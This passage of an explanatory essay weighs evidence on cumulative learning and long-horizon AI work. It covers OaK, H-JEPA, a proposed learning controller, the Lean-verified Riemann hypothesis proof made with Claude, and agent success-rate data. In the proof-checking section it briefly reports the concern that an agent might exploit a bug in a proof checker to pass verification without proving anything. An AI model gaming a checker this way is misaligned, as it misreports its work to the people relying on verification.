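The robot can then build new features, such as holding a tray while standing, on top of the old ones. The same process would therefore produce both larger actions and accumulated concepts. According to the blogger galtay's notes on the conference talk, Sutton expects the levels of abstraction to keep rising until the agent runs out of computing power.

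Every part of OaK keeps learning while the agent is in use. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the abstract of the talk, the agent also learns a separate learning rate for each weight. A method that Sutton published in 1992 suggests how this could work. It raises a weight's rate when successive corrections push the weight the same way and lowers it when they cancel out. In a lecture at MIT, reported by the student newspaper The Tech (2026), Sutton argued that the world is too complex for designers to build in the abstractions beforehand, so an agent has to "get more complex [at runtime]".

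The middle of this plan has some experimental support. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) deals with a weakness of the usual subgoals. If an agent's only aim is to reach a doorway, it learns the quickest route, even if that route is costly. The paper's subproblems keep the ordinary rewards and add a bonus for the feature the agent ends with:

score = rewards along the way + value of the final situation + bonus for the feature

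Suppose the bonus is 5, the final situation has the same value whichever route the agent takes, and the penalty is 3 for a short route across a wet floor and 1 for a dry route. The wet route scores 2 more than that value and the dry route 4 more, so the agent learns to take the dry one. If the penalty for every route were more than 5, the agent would do better not to go.

In a small four-room grid world, options learned this way were more useful for planning than options learned from other kinds of subproblem. But the researchers ran the steps one after another instead of together. They left creating features for a later extension and proposed the name Oak for the version that would include it.

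That missing step is probably the hardest, because a robot could measure countless things about its situation besides the height of its head. OaK's approach is to create many features, rank them, and keep the ones that help. The agent can judge whether a feature helps only after learning an option and a model for it, so each bad feature wastes a lot of experience.

According to galtay's notes, an OaK agent runs eight processes in parallel, and Sutton graded their progress from "Seems done" to "Lots of ideas, but no specific proposal". He used another grade for parts that would be finished if continual deep learning worked, so OaK depends on solving plasticity loss and forgetting first.

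### What Oak Lab has to scale up

Sutton and Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving Keen Technologies, the AI company founded by the video-game programmer John Carmack. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab's approach as learning from experience instead of from large datasets. The founders told Sequoia Capital that they want to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can draw 700 watts.

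Rich Sutton called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and wrote that it needed "fundamentally new ideas", in a statement reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. His view is close to the strong reading of Russell's claim, although optimists about scaling often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson".

The kind of learning he wants exists on a small scale. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns from each moment of experience once, as it happens, and then discards it. To give credit to earlier decisions without storing them, the agent keeps a running trace for each weight:

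new trace = γλ × old trace + current influence of the weight

γ is the discount factor and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old influences fade. If γλ is 0.9, an influence from 20 steps ago still counts for 12%. When the agent does better or worse than it expected, it changes each weight in proportion to its trace.

The agent also needs a memory, because it can't see everything at once. An exact method for training memory one step at a time has existed since the 1980s, but for an ordinary network the number of operations per step grows with the fourth power of the number of memory units. That is about 17 million operations for 64 units and 10^16 for 10,000. The paper uses units that each feed back only to themselves, which makes the amount of computation manageable.

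The agent solved all five memory tasks in one collection about as well as a standard algorithm that learns from stored batches. It also controlled simulated robots with some of their sensor readings hidden. But its networks were only 64 units wide. A layer that connects each of 64 units to each of 64 others has 4,096 weights, so these networks are many millions of times smaller than the one Oak Lab wants to build.

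No leading model uses OaK, and nobody has published a test of the whole design. Most of its parts are decades old, so a working version would combine existing ideas in a new way, unless creating good features requires an idea nobody has had yet.

### Planning at several levels with a world model

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, wants machines to learn a hierarchy of world models. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with Manyika (2026), he argues that nobody can predict the distant future in detail, so a planner that looks further ahead must leave more out. People don't use chemistry to predict human behaviour, for instance, because the details are unmanageable and unnecessary at that scale.

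LeCun's alternative to predicting every detail is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns each image into a short list of numbers. Another, the predictor, takes that list and an action and predicts the list for the next image. Training adjusts both networks to make the predictions accurate, so the encoder tends to leave out details the predictor can't predict. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same list, so training includes a penalty that forces the lists to vary.

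Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, stacked several of these models on top of one another. Each level takes its input from the one below and predicts twice as far ahead in a single step. A three-level system plans a route through a maze as follows:

1. It encodes the current view and a picture of the goal at all three levels.
2. At the top level, it starts with guesses at a sequence of large actions and adjusts them until the predicted final state is as close as possible to the goal.
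3. The first state in that plan becomes a subgoal for the middle level, which finds smaller actions that lead there.
4. The lowest level does the same for the middle level's first subgoal, and its actions are actual movements.
5. The agent carries out a few movements, looks again, and repeats the process.

The adjustment in step 2 uses the same mathematics as training, except that it changes the planned actions and leaves the weights alone.

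The largest gain came in a simulated maze where a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal, working mainly from images. The table gives the share of mazes it solved. The last column shows the results when the researchers used only the lowest level to plan but measured the distance to the goal with whichever higher level worked best.

| Levels | Planning at every level | Planning only at the lowest level |
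|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | |
| 2 | 39% | 31% |
| 3 | 73% | 22% |
| 4 | 63% | 27% |

The higher levels had lost most of the information about the robot's legs but kept its position, although nobody had told the system which was important. Measuring distance in this simpler form helped a little, but most of the improvement at three levels required planning in stages too. Planning in stages wasn't enough by itself, since a rival design that planned at three levels but described the world the same way at each solved little more than half as many mazes. The drop from three levels to four is within the margin of error.

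Results were weaker elsewhere. In a task where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, two levels did at least as well as one, but three did badly. Zhang and colleagues think this was probably because the training recordings were short, which left the three-level model with 58% as much training material as the single-level one. On videos of real robots, two levels produced plans closer to an expert's movements than one level did, but the researchers only compared the plans with recordings and haven't yet tried the system on a physical robot.

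The rule of keeping whatever is predictable also caused a problem with the robot videos. The background in a video hardly changes, which makes it the easiest thing to predict, so the encoder kept the room and discarded the robot. Planning failed completely until the researchers required the network to work out the robot's action from two successive states. In this case people had to tell the system what mattered, which is the judgement that Russell wanted machines to make.

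H-JEPA partly addresses his 2019 complaint that algorithms couldn't construct a hierarchy of actions. It learned from recordings what each larger step does, but the researchers chose the number of levels and the length of the steps. Each step lasts a fixed time, whereas an option ends when its purpose is achieved. Zhang and colleagues list steps of variable length as future work.

The timescales are also short. In the version that *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes, one step at the lowest level covers five simulation steps, and one at the fourth level covers 40. If each of the 1.3 billion physical actions in Russell's conference trip counts as one simulation step, a system whose steps doubled in length at each level would need 29 levels to cover the trip in one step. With tenfold increases, it would need ten levels, but each level would have to predict across a much larger gap.

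Planning is slow too, because at each level the system starts with 25 to 800 guesses and may refine each up to 90 times before the agent moves. *WARP-JEPA* improves the engineering of the same idea by replacing this search with a network that proposes good plans in one pass, from which the planner picks the best.

LeCun says that language models don't search for solutions in this sense, and that generating many answers and choosing the best is a very primitive form of search. He believes AI still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". H-JEPA is probably the clearest example in this group of a new way to represent and decide, and it supports his view for movement and vision, where small details change quickly and words help little. It doesn't show that work done in text needs the same method, and language models without it already complete software tasks that take a person many hours.

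### A controller that decides how to learn

Even a system with good memory, adaptable weights and a hierarchy of plans would need a way to select when to use each. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, point out that engineers now make these decisions, choosing the data, the order of the training stages and when training stops. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, decides for herself whether to play with it, watch another child, follow an adult's instructions or imagine what it might do.

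Their proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observation, as a language model does in pretraining, and System B learns by acting, as in reinforcement learning. Each makes up for a weakness in the other. System A can give System B a world model and a simpler set of actions. System B can collect the data System A needs, including the results of experiments that separate causes from coincidences.

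System M, the controller, connects and disconnects the parts based on a few signals, such as how uncertain the other systems are and how wrong their predictions have been. It doesn't handle images or movements itself. If predictions in a new room keep failing, for example, it could send the agent to explore and direct the results to System A. When nothing is happening, it could replay stored memories for both systems to learn from, much as animals' brains do during sleep.

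Dupoux and colleagues propose to find System M by imitating evolution. An outer program creates an agent with a fixed controller, lets it learn for a whole simulated lifetime, and then scores it. The program uses the scores from many lifetimes to improve the next generation's starting design. Each lifetime provides only one data point, so they expect to need millions of lifetimes, each with millions of pieces of experience. At one image per second, a year of waking life is about 21 million images, and a million such years would be 2.1 × 10^13. That is somewhat more than the number of tokens used to train Llama 3 70B, though an image takes more work to process than a token. That much data is conceivable. The simulated worlds are a bigger obstacle, because they have to be realistic, varied and much faster than real time.

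The paper presents its design as a blueprint and reports no experiments. According to the paper, fully autonomous, broad learning systems are "probably decades away", and test-time training and similar methods are minor variations on a rigid system. Most of the design's ingredients are familiar, and the paper lists existing work on many parts of System M, including Kirkpatrick's method against forgetting. If the design worked, it would combine these ingredients in a new and very ambitious way.

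They also write that current models learn essentially nothing once deployed, but this claim gives too little weight to learning in the context window. As one test of an autonomous learner, they suggest comparing how many tries it and a person need to learn a new video game. ARC-AGI-3 is close to such a test. Six months after the paper appeared, GPT-6 Astra beat the median person on nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 levels with fixed weights and a suitable harness, so a model didn't need a System M, at least for short games.

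Another of their tests compares how much exposure a system and a child need to learn a language. Current models fail it by a wide margin. By age 13, a child has heard perhaps 100 million words, while Llama 3 70B trained on more than 100,000 times as much text. This gap is a good argument that people learn in some way that present methods don't capture. It matters less for Russell's definition, which concerns only how quickly the finished system learns.

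## Case reports of very long projects done with AI

Experiments on long tasks mostly cover minutes or hours of work, and the longest runs last a few days. Evidence about longer projects comes from case reports, in which people describe a single project, usually one that succeeded. The most striking report concerns a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after about six weeks of work with the company's model, Claude.

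The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the primes are spread. Bernhard Riemann stated it in terms of the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. An equivalent version uses a weighted count of the primes, ψ(X). Each whole number up to X that is a power of a prime p adds ln p to the count, and every other number adds nothing. The count is always fairly close to X, and the hypothesis amounts to saying that it stays very close:

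|ψ(X) − X| < √X × (ln X)² / (8π), for every X from 74 upwards

When X is a trillion, the difference can be no more than about 30 million, or 0.003%.

Alpöge released 17,374,215 lines of code in 175,187 files instead of an ordinary paper, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The code is in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. It proves five main theorems, which extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. The proof doesn't cover all of the broader conjectures mathematicians have made about other L-functions, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out.

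### Checking 17 million lines

A small program called the kernel checks each step of a Lean proof against basic rules of logic. A proof that passes could still mislead if it proved an easier statement than the famous one, assumed something it should have proved, or relied on a bug in the kernel.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers spent a day ruling these out. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

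Two of the checking programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that he wrote one of them because AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

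It helped that the problem was famous. Days later, Anthropic released a Lean proof of a conjecture in the theory of computation. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the company acknowledged that only AI systems had judged whether the Lean statements matched the mathematical claims.

The checks are very strong evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped with the verification, told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*) that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but not what the proof was. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December it had not decided whether to award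 the prize.

### Who supplied the ideas

Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 about a similar problem in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method proves a limit on how many solutions an equation can have by constructing a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but has a repeated root at every solution. If the polynomial has degree D and each solution is a root repeated at least m times, there can be at most D/m solutions, because a polynomial can't have more roots than its degree, even counting repeats. For example, if the degree is 1,000 and each root is repeated at least 20 times, there are at most 50 solutions.

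To confirm that a polynomial has a repeated root, mathematicians differentiate it, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he found a substitute in a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. He says Claude suggested a chain of length √X for counting primes up to X, which means about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million.

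*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a note in which Alpöge says he had the idea of combining two techniques from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right counterpart in the real problem. He says Claude then made tens of contributions as surprising as the length of the chain, and "far outpaced" him near the end.

His timeline begins on 6 October with an OpenAI announcement about Stepanov's method. On the same day, OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone. Alpöge tried several approaches during October. The combination that worked came on 15 November, and the generalised version followed the next day.

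The human contribution was large. Alpöge chose the problem, the argument to adapt and the setting for it. He has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton, and after finishing his first degree he said that his dream was to solve this problem. But he acknowledged limited mastery of some of the mathematics in the proof, particularly higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), so Claude must have done more than fill in details he already knew how to supply.

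Nearly everything known about this division of work comes from Alpöge. He works for Anthropic, which sells Claude, and he released the proof the day after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic declined to comment for Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. Alpöge's note also gave the length of a written version as more than 250,000 pages. Many news reports repeated this figure, but he later said it was a joke, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The Lean code can't confirm his account of the division of work, because it doesn't record who proposed each step or how many approaches failed.

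An earlier attempt gives some idea of how much the guidance mattered. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function. The resulting paper, Claude (2026), credits Jarred Sumner, a programmer, with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. The company's mathematicians, including Alpöge, studied the result afterwards. Simply asking for a proof was evidently not enough in August. By November, however, OpenAI had published its results, and Alpöge was using an internal version of Claude that may have been more capable, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of his guidance.

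### Intermediate goals over six weeks

The structure of the code suggests that Claude chose very many intermediate goals. The final argument needs only 6.6% of the library, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. The rest builds the tools for it, many of them from established theories that nobody had put into Lean before. Someone had to work out which tools the argument needed and prove them in a workable order. The project averaged nearly 400,000 lines a day, so Alpöge can't have made most of these choices himself.

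Many of these goals were probably easy to recognise, since a Lean proof can't be completed while a required tool is missing. It is harder to decide which approach to spend the next two weeks on, or when to give one up. Alpöge seems to have made most of those decisions, at least until the last few days. Nobody has reported whether the harness followed one plan throughout or he restarted the work with new instructions each day. The case is therefore good evidence that Claude can divide up a huge task once it has a direction, but much weaker evidence that it can choose the direction.

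Exact checking also removed one of the main difficulties of long projects, which is that errors can accumulate unnoticed. If Claude had a 99% chance of getting each of the 175,187 files right and nobody checked them, the chance that every file was right would be roughly 1 in 10^765. If a program instead rejected each faulty file immediately and Claude tried again until it succeeded, the project would take only about 1% more attempts than there are files.

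The kernel checks that a file is correct, but not that it is a sensible way to reach the goal. Volunteers used automatic tools to find code that the final theorems never used, and deleting it would shorten the library by at most about 8%. Yet five days after the release, a group at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Alpöge himself described the original as full of garbage. Most of its code did contribute to the result, but by a very roundabout route, so its 17 million lines are a poor measure of how far ahead Claude planned.

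### A library of checked results as memory

Once Claude has proved a theorem in Lean, later files can use it by name. The context window then has to hold only the theorem's exact statement, not its proof, which saves room just as short descriptions of skill files do.

At ten tokens a line, the library would come to about 170 million tokens, which would fill more than 80 of the largest context windows, so Claude can't have had all of it in context at once. If Anthropic left the weights unchanged during the project, as developers normally do, a system with fixed weights built on its own earlier results for weeks. The system also avoided catastrophic forgetting, because adding new theorems to the library doesn't alter the old ones.

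Voyager's library of Minecraft programs worked in a similar way, but GPT-4 decided whether each program had succeeded, and it could be wrong. A library of theorems checked by Lean's kernel is much more reliable than an agent's ordinary notes, because each theorem states the conditions under which it applies and the kernel rejects any proof that uses it without showing that they hold. If an agent writes "this supplier delivers late in winter", no similar check stops it from relying on that note after the supplier changes its lorries.

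The library also depends on Mathlib, which people had built up over years and which is about seven times as large as the library itself.

Other organisations can build on the result without access to Claude's weights. On 29 November Axiom Math announced an extension to functions associated with other number systems, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The extension's code compiles but assumes three outside results without proving them, and reviewers still had to confirm that Axiom Math had stated them correctly. If the extension holds up, Axiom Math used another organisation's stored results to produce a new result within nine days.

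It is less clear whether Claude formed new concepts, as Russell's account of cumulative learning requires. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since explained the main argument in 15 steps. The argument connects the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, and constructs objects whose high divisibility conflicts with limits on their size.

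For example, a positive whole number that can be halved 20 times without a remainder must be at least 2^20, or about a million. If someone also proves that the number is smaller than a million, the two results conflict, so one of the assumptions must be false.

From this description, the proof looks more like Tao's new connection than a new type of mathematics. But Rubinstein's 265-page draft was still incomplete, and he wrote it with help from several AI models, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times that, at first glance, the proof used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. His colleague James Maynard thought it was too early to tell how much of the proof was new theory and how much came from existing techniques. If Claude did form new theory, that would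 be strong evidence that a model built by present methods can do what Russell thought it couldn't. A new connection would still be an impressive use of accumulated knowledge, but it would be weaker evidence that such a model can form new concepts.

The shorter version provides better-documented evidence about concepts. Luke Sernau, an Anthropic researcher, led the rewrite, and Claude wrote all of the code and documentation. Sernau's method was to replace each definition with its full meaning until the proof became one long argument. He then looked for simplifications that the old divisions had hidden, and packed the result into definitions again. Some parts needed completely new arguments. This reorganisation resembles forming the concept of doubles in Russell's backgammon example. But the method came from Sernau, so the rewrite doesn't show that Claude would have thought of reorganising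 its knowledge.

The growing library also doesn't show that Claude became better at mathematics, since it could have finished the project without improving. To test for improvement, researchers could measure how much the library raises performance over a series of related problems, as Asawa and colleagues did for other kinds of memory. They would also have to separate the benefit of ready-made theorems from any improvement in how the model chooses its approach.

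### A port with a complete specification

One engineer supervised about 50 parallel AI workflows that translated Bun, Jarred Sumner's program for running JavaScript, from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. They translated 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, an average of almost 49,000 lines a day.

This was a very large task by human standards, but the old program already defined what every part should do and how the parts fitted together, so most of the difficult questions were settled. An agent unsure whether its translation was right could in principle run both versions and compare the results. The existing files also offered a natural way to divide the work among 50 workflows.

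The port therefore shows that AI can quickly complete a very large amount of connected work. It provides little evidence about whether AI can discover useful larger actions, because Bun's programmers had chosen the program's functions and structure years earlier. The Riemann project was harder in this respect. Although Alpöge and Claude knew exactly what they wanted to prove, they had to work out how to prove it.

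### Research that no program could mark

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study of two projects that had neither a finished example to copy nor an exact test of success. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training.

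The agents did all of the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A run with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

These agents could carry out a long series of steps but didn't produce research that experts accepted. An agent gets frequent feedback while writing and running experiments, because broken code usually fails visibly. It gets no such feedback when an experiment doesn't answer the question or the evidence is too weak for the conclusion. This fits Russell's view that the hard part is judging which intermediate steps are worth taking. However, the experts who judged the work had already answered the same questions in their own way, and may have been less open to a different approach than other experts would be.

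The models also differed. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude four months after the study appeared, and that version may well be better at research than Opus 4.8. Comparing the cases therefore can't show whether exact checking, expert guidance or a stronger model made the difference.

### Successes without a count of failures

A single verified success refutes a claim that something is impossible. After November 2026, nobody can reasonably claim that AI built by present methods can't contribute important steps to a project that lasts weeks, but one success doesn't show how often such a project would work.

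If 300 groups each try to solve a famous problem with AI and each has a 1% chance, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds. The public would then read a detailed account of the success and hear little about the roughly 297 failures. The same account could appear if the success rate were 50%, so readers can't tell from its existence alone whether the method is dependable or the group got lucky.

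More successes make luck a less plausible explanation. AI has helped to solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September. OpenAI alone released 722 papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The company has since retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. But readers can't calculate a success rate unless OpenAI also reports how many problems its models attempted.

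Companies can also make up for a low success rate by running many attempts at once. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. According to the company's account, as summarised in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026), the successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once and took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution, then another 17 to write and verify it in Lean. The first stage alone equals about 100 years of running time for a single agent. The agents did build on earlier work, since OpenAI fed an intermediate result about a related equation back into the search. But with so many agents, a project can succeed even if most of them choose badly, provided there is a way to recognise the few good results.

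Correct solutions are unusually easy to recognise in mathematics. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Planning a wedding takes far fewer steps than proving the Riemann hypothesis, but guests change their minds, and the planner can't hold the event 10,000 times and keep the best one.

Kirgis and colleagues reported failures, so success evidently wasn't their reason for publishing. That makes their study more informative about ordinary research than a celebrated success would be. But two cases are very few, and an agent that succeeded on half of all such questions would fail both a quarter of the time.

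## Evidence from AI used in real work

OpenAI counts how often coding agents, such as its own Codex, succeed and fail at the research tasks its staff give them. It published its first figures in September 2026 and a fuller update on 18 November.

### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

On tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A success means that nobody had to step in, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

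The September figures were less strict. Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. According to The Rundown AI, the September charts also left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which can greatly affect the success rate. Suppose 35 out of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 25 are unclear. Leaving out the unclear ones gives a success rate of 47%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 60%.

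Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from its update, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Three rows are broad categories that may overlap with the narrower tasks.

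| Work given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

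The agents do best at monitoring training runs, even though a run can last for weeks, probably because each check is a small, separate decision. By contrast, code for running models has to fit into a large existing system, where a mistake can affect many other parts. But the tasks in different rows may also differ in length, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of work.

As on METR's tasks, length seems to be only part of the problem. If failure were equally likely at every moment, a 46% success rate would fall to 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI reports 35%. Alternatively, researchers may hand over a long task only when it looks especially suitable, which would keep the rate up.

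OpenAI's researchers named some of the other causes in interviews. According to TechRadar, agents still struggle with research judgement, software quality and planning experiments, and work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Even so, in one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024 (Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026)).

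The rise from March to October is weak evidence about the cumulative use of knowledge. OpenAI released new models during those months, and a better model can succeed more often without learning anything from its predecessor's work at the company. To find out whether agents learn on the job, OpenAI could keep one model fixed and compare its success rates on similar tasks in its first and sixth months. For comparison, it would also need to run a copy that started each task without any notes.

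### Sixteen minutes at 80% success

Succeeding about half the time may be enough for an assistant whose work somebody checks, but it's not enough for a worker nobody supervises. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam therefore looks at the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. He puts it at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart, covering a single period, when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

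Naam compares these figures with much longer estimates derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR tested, the 80% time horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. The resulting estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long as its real tasks, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times as long.

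Naam also argues that the gap is widening. Progress is 14 points a year on Epoch's index and 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version. If each doubling of the horizon corresponds to five points, horizons should double about every four months, but he finds that the 80% figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October.

As a rough check, the table below applies METR's success curve to OpenAI's published rates. It uses the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, as the task lengths.

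| Length of task completed | March | October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve far below the two-hour tasks. Still, October's figure matches Naam's, and the slow growth also supports his conclusion that progress is slow. At 50% success, however, progress was much faster, with a doubling time of five months. That is longer than the 3.6 months Kinniment and colleagues found on METR's new tasks, but shorter than the seven months METR first estimated in 2025. Naam's conclusion therefore depends on the success rate he chose. His choice is reasonable for someone who wants to replace a worker, but less so for someone who wants to know whether the underlying ability is improving.

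### Unclear requests, expert timing and the choice of tasks

People sometimes give agents requests that are impossible to carry out as written. If 15% of requests were like this, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were, it could not reach 80%, however short the tasks. A fairly small share of impossible requests can therefore greatly shorten the 80% horizon and hide real improvement in the model.

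Naam had already allowed for this by adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools, which made his figure of 16 minutes higher than the one OpenAI's data give directly. He reports that the uncertainty barely affects his conclusions. Arguably, no adjustment for ambiguity is needed, because a good employee asks what an unclear request means or works it out from the context. An agent that can't do this lacks a useful ability, although OpenAI's measure would count asking for help as a failure if a person had to step in.

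Another reply is that METR's task lengths reflect how long generally skilled programmers take, while an expert in the subject may be up to ten times faster. A researcher at OpenAI is usually an expert on the system she works with, so a task that METR would count as ten hours might appear in OpenAI's records as one hour.

Naam replies, correctly, that a tenfold correction isn't enough to close a gap of 33 or 41 times. It would reduce the gap to three- or fourfold, which is about two doublings, or six to eight months of progress at the pace of METR's new results. But ten is an upper estimate, and nobody knows how close OpenAI's time estimates are to expert times, so the real correction could be much smaller.

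Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warns that changes in what its staff delegate may account for some of the rise since March. In principle, they could account for all of it. Suppose an agent completes 60% of clearly specified tasks and 10% of vague ones. If clear tasks make up 26% of the total, the overall success rate is 23%. If their share grows to 72%, the rate rises to 46%, even though the agent is no better at either kind.

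The bias could also run the other way, because people tend to trust improved agents with harder work, which lowers the success rate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that researchers gave agents more complex and longer-running tasks over the first eight months of the year. By October each researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Such growth is unlikely to have come only from easier tasks.

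OpenAI could measure the effect by saving a random sample of the tasks its staff delegated in March, along with the code as it stood then, and giving them to each new model. The success rate would then change only with the models and their tools. Until OpenAI or another company does this, the trend in these records is weaker evidence than the low level of reliability they show. Both companies' records suggest that agents in real research work are dependable only on tasks that take minutes, though they complete a good share of those that take hours.

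The original forecast in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, looks much less accurate. Naam says it overestimated the length of real tasks AI could complete by a factor of more than 100, and that correcting tenfold for expertise would still leave a tenfold error. He acknowledges *AI 2027* did warn that benchmark times and real ones might differ greatly.

### Testing models on an organisation's own work

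An outside test can avoid part of the selection problem, because the researchers choose the tasks and give every model the same ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on such a test at Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, even though two of them have the highest scores on Epoch's index of capabilities.

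This is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't guarantee acceptable work. But a model could miss an employee standard for very different reasons. It might lose track of a long job. It might write a competent report that ignores something every employee knows, such as which data source the organisation no longer trusts. Or it might misread a graph or support a conclusion with weak evidence, which would be a mistake on a task of any length.

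Only losing track of the task would directly support Russell's point about long timescales. Missing workplace knowledge is closer to his point about cumulative learning, because employees gain that knowledge over months of experience. But new employees lack it too and can still learn, so lacking it doesn't show that an AI can't learn. The overall result doesn't show which of these causes was responsible.

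Epoch could separate these causes by varying one condition at a time. Splitting a task into short parts, each with its own instructions, would help a model that loses track. Supplying the background documents an employee would know would help one that lacks workplace knowledge. If neither change helped, poor judgement or poor accuracy would be a more likely cause. Skilled outsiders could attempt the same tasks without the documents to show how much of the standard depends on having worked at Epoch.

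Freelance jobs require less workplace knowledge, because an outside worker normally starts from the client's instructions. The Decoder reported in July that AI agents tested on freelance projects completed 16% of them to a professional standard, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. Each agent had up to 24 hours of computing time on a virtual machine with more than 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D graphics and Audacity for sound. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent then revised it.

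Agents still failed about five out of six projects, and unfamiliarity with one company can't explain most of those failures. They may have lacked skill with pictures, sound and graphical software, which matters less in Epoch's kind of work. But their success rate rose sixfold in eight months, so the limit doesn't look fixed. Better models may not account for all of that gain, because the researchers also gave agents the ability to operate graphical programs directly.

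### Can AI find the missing ideas?

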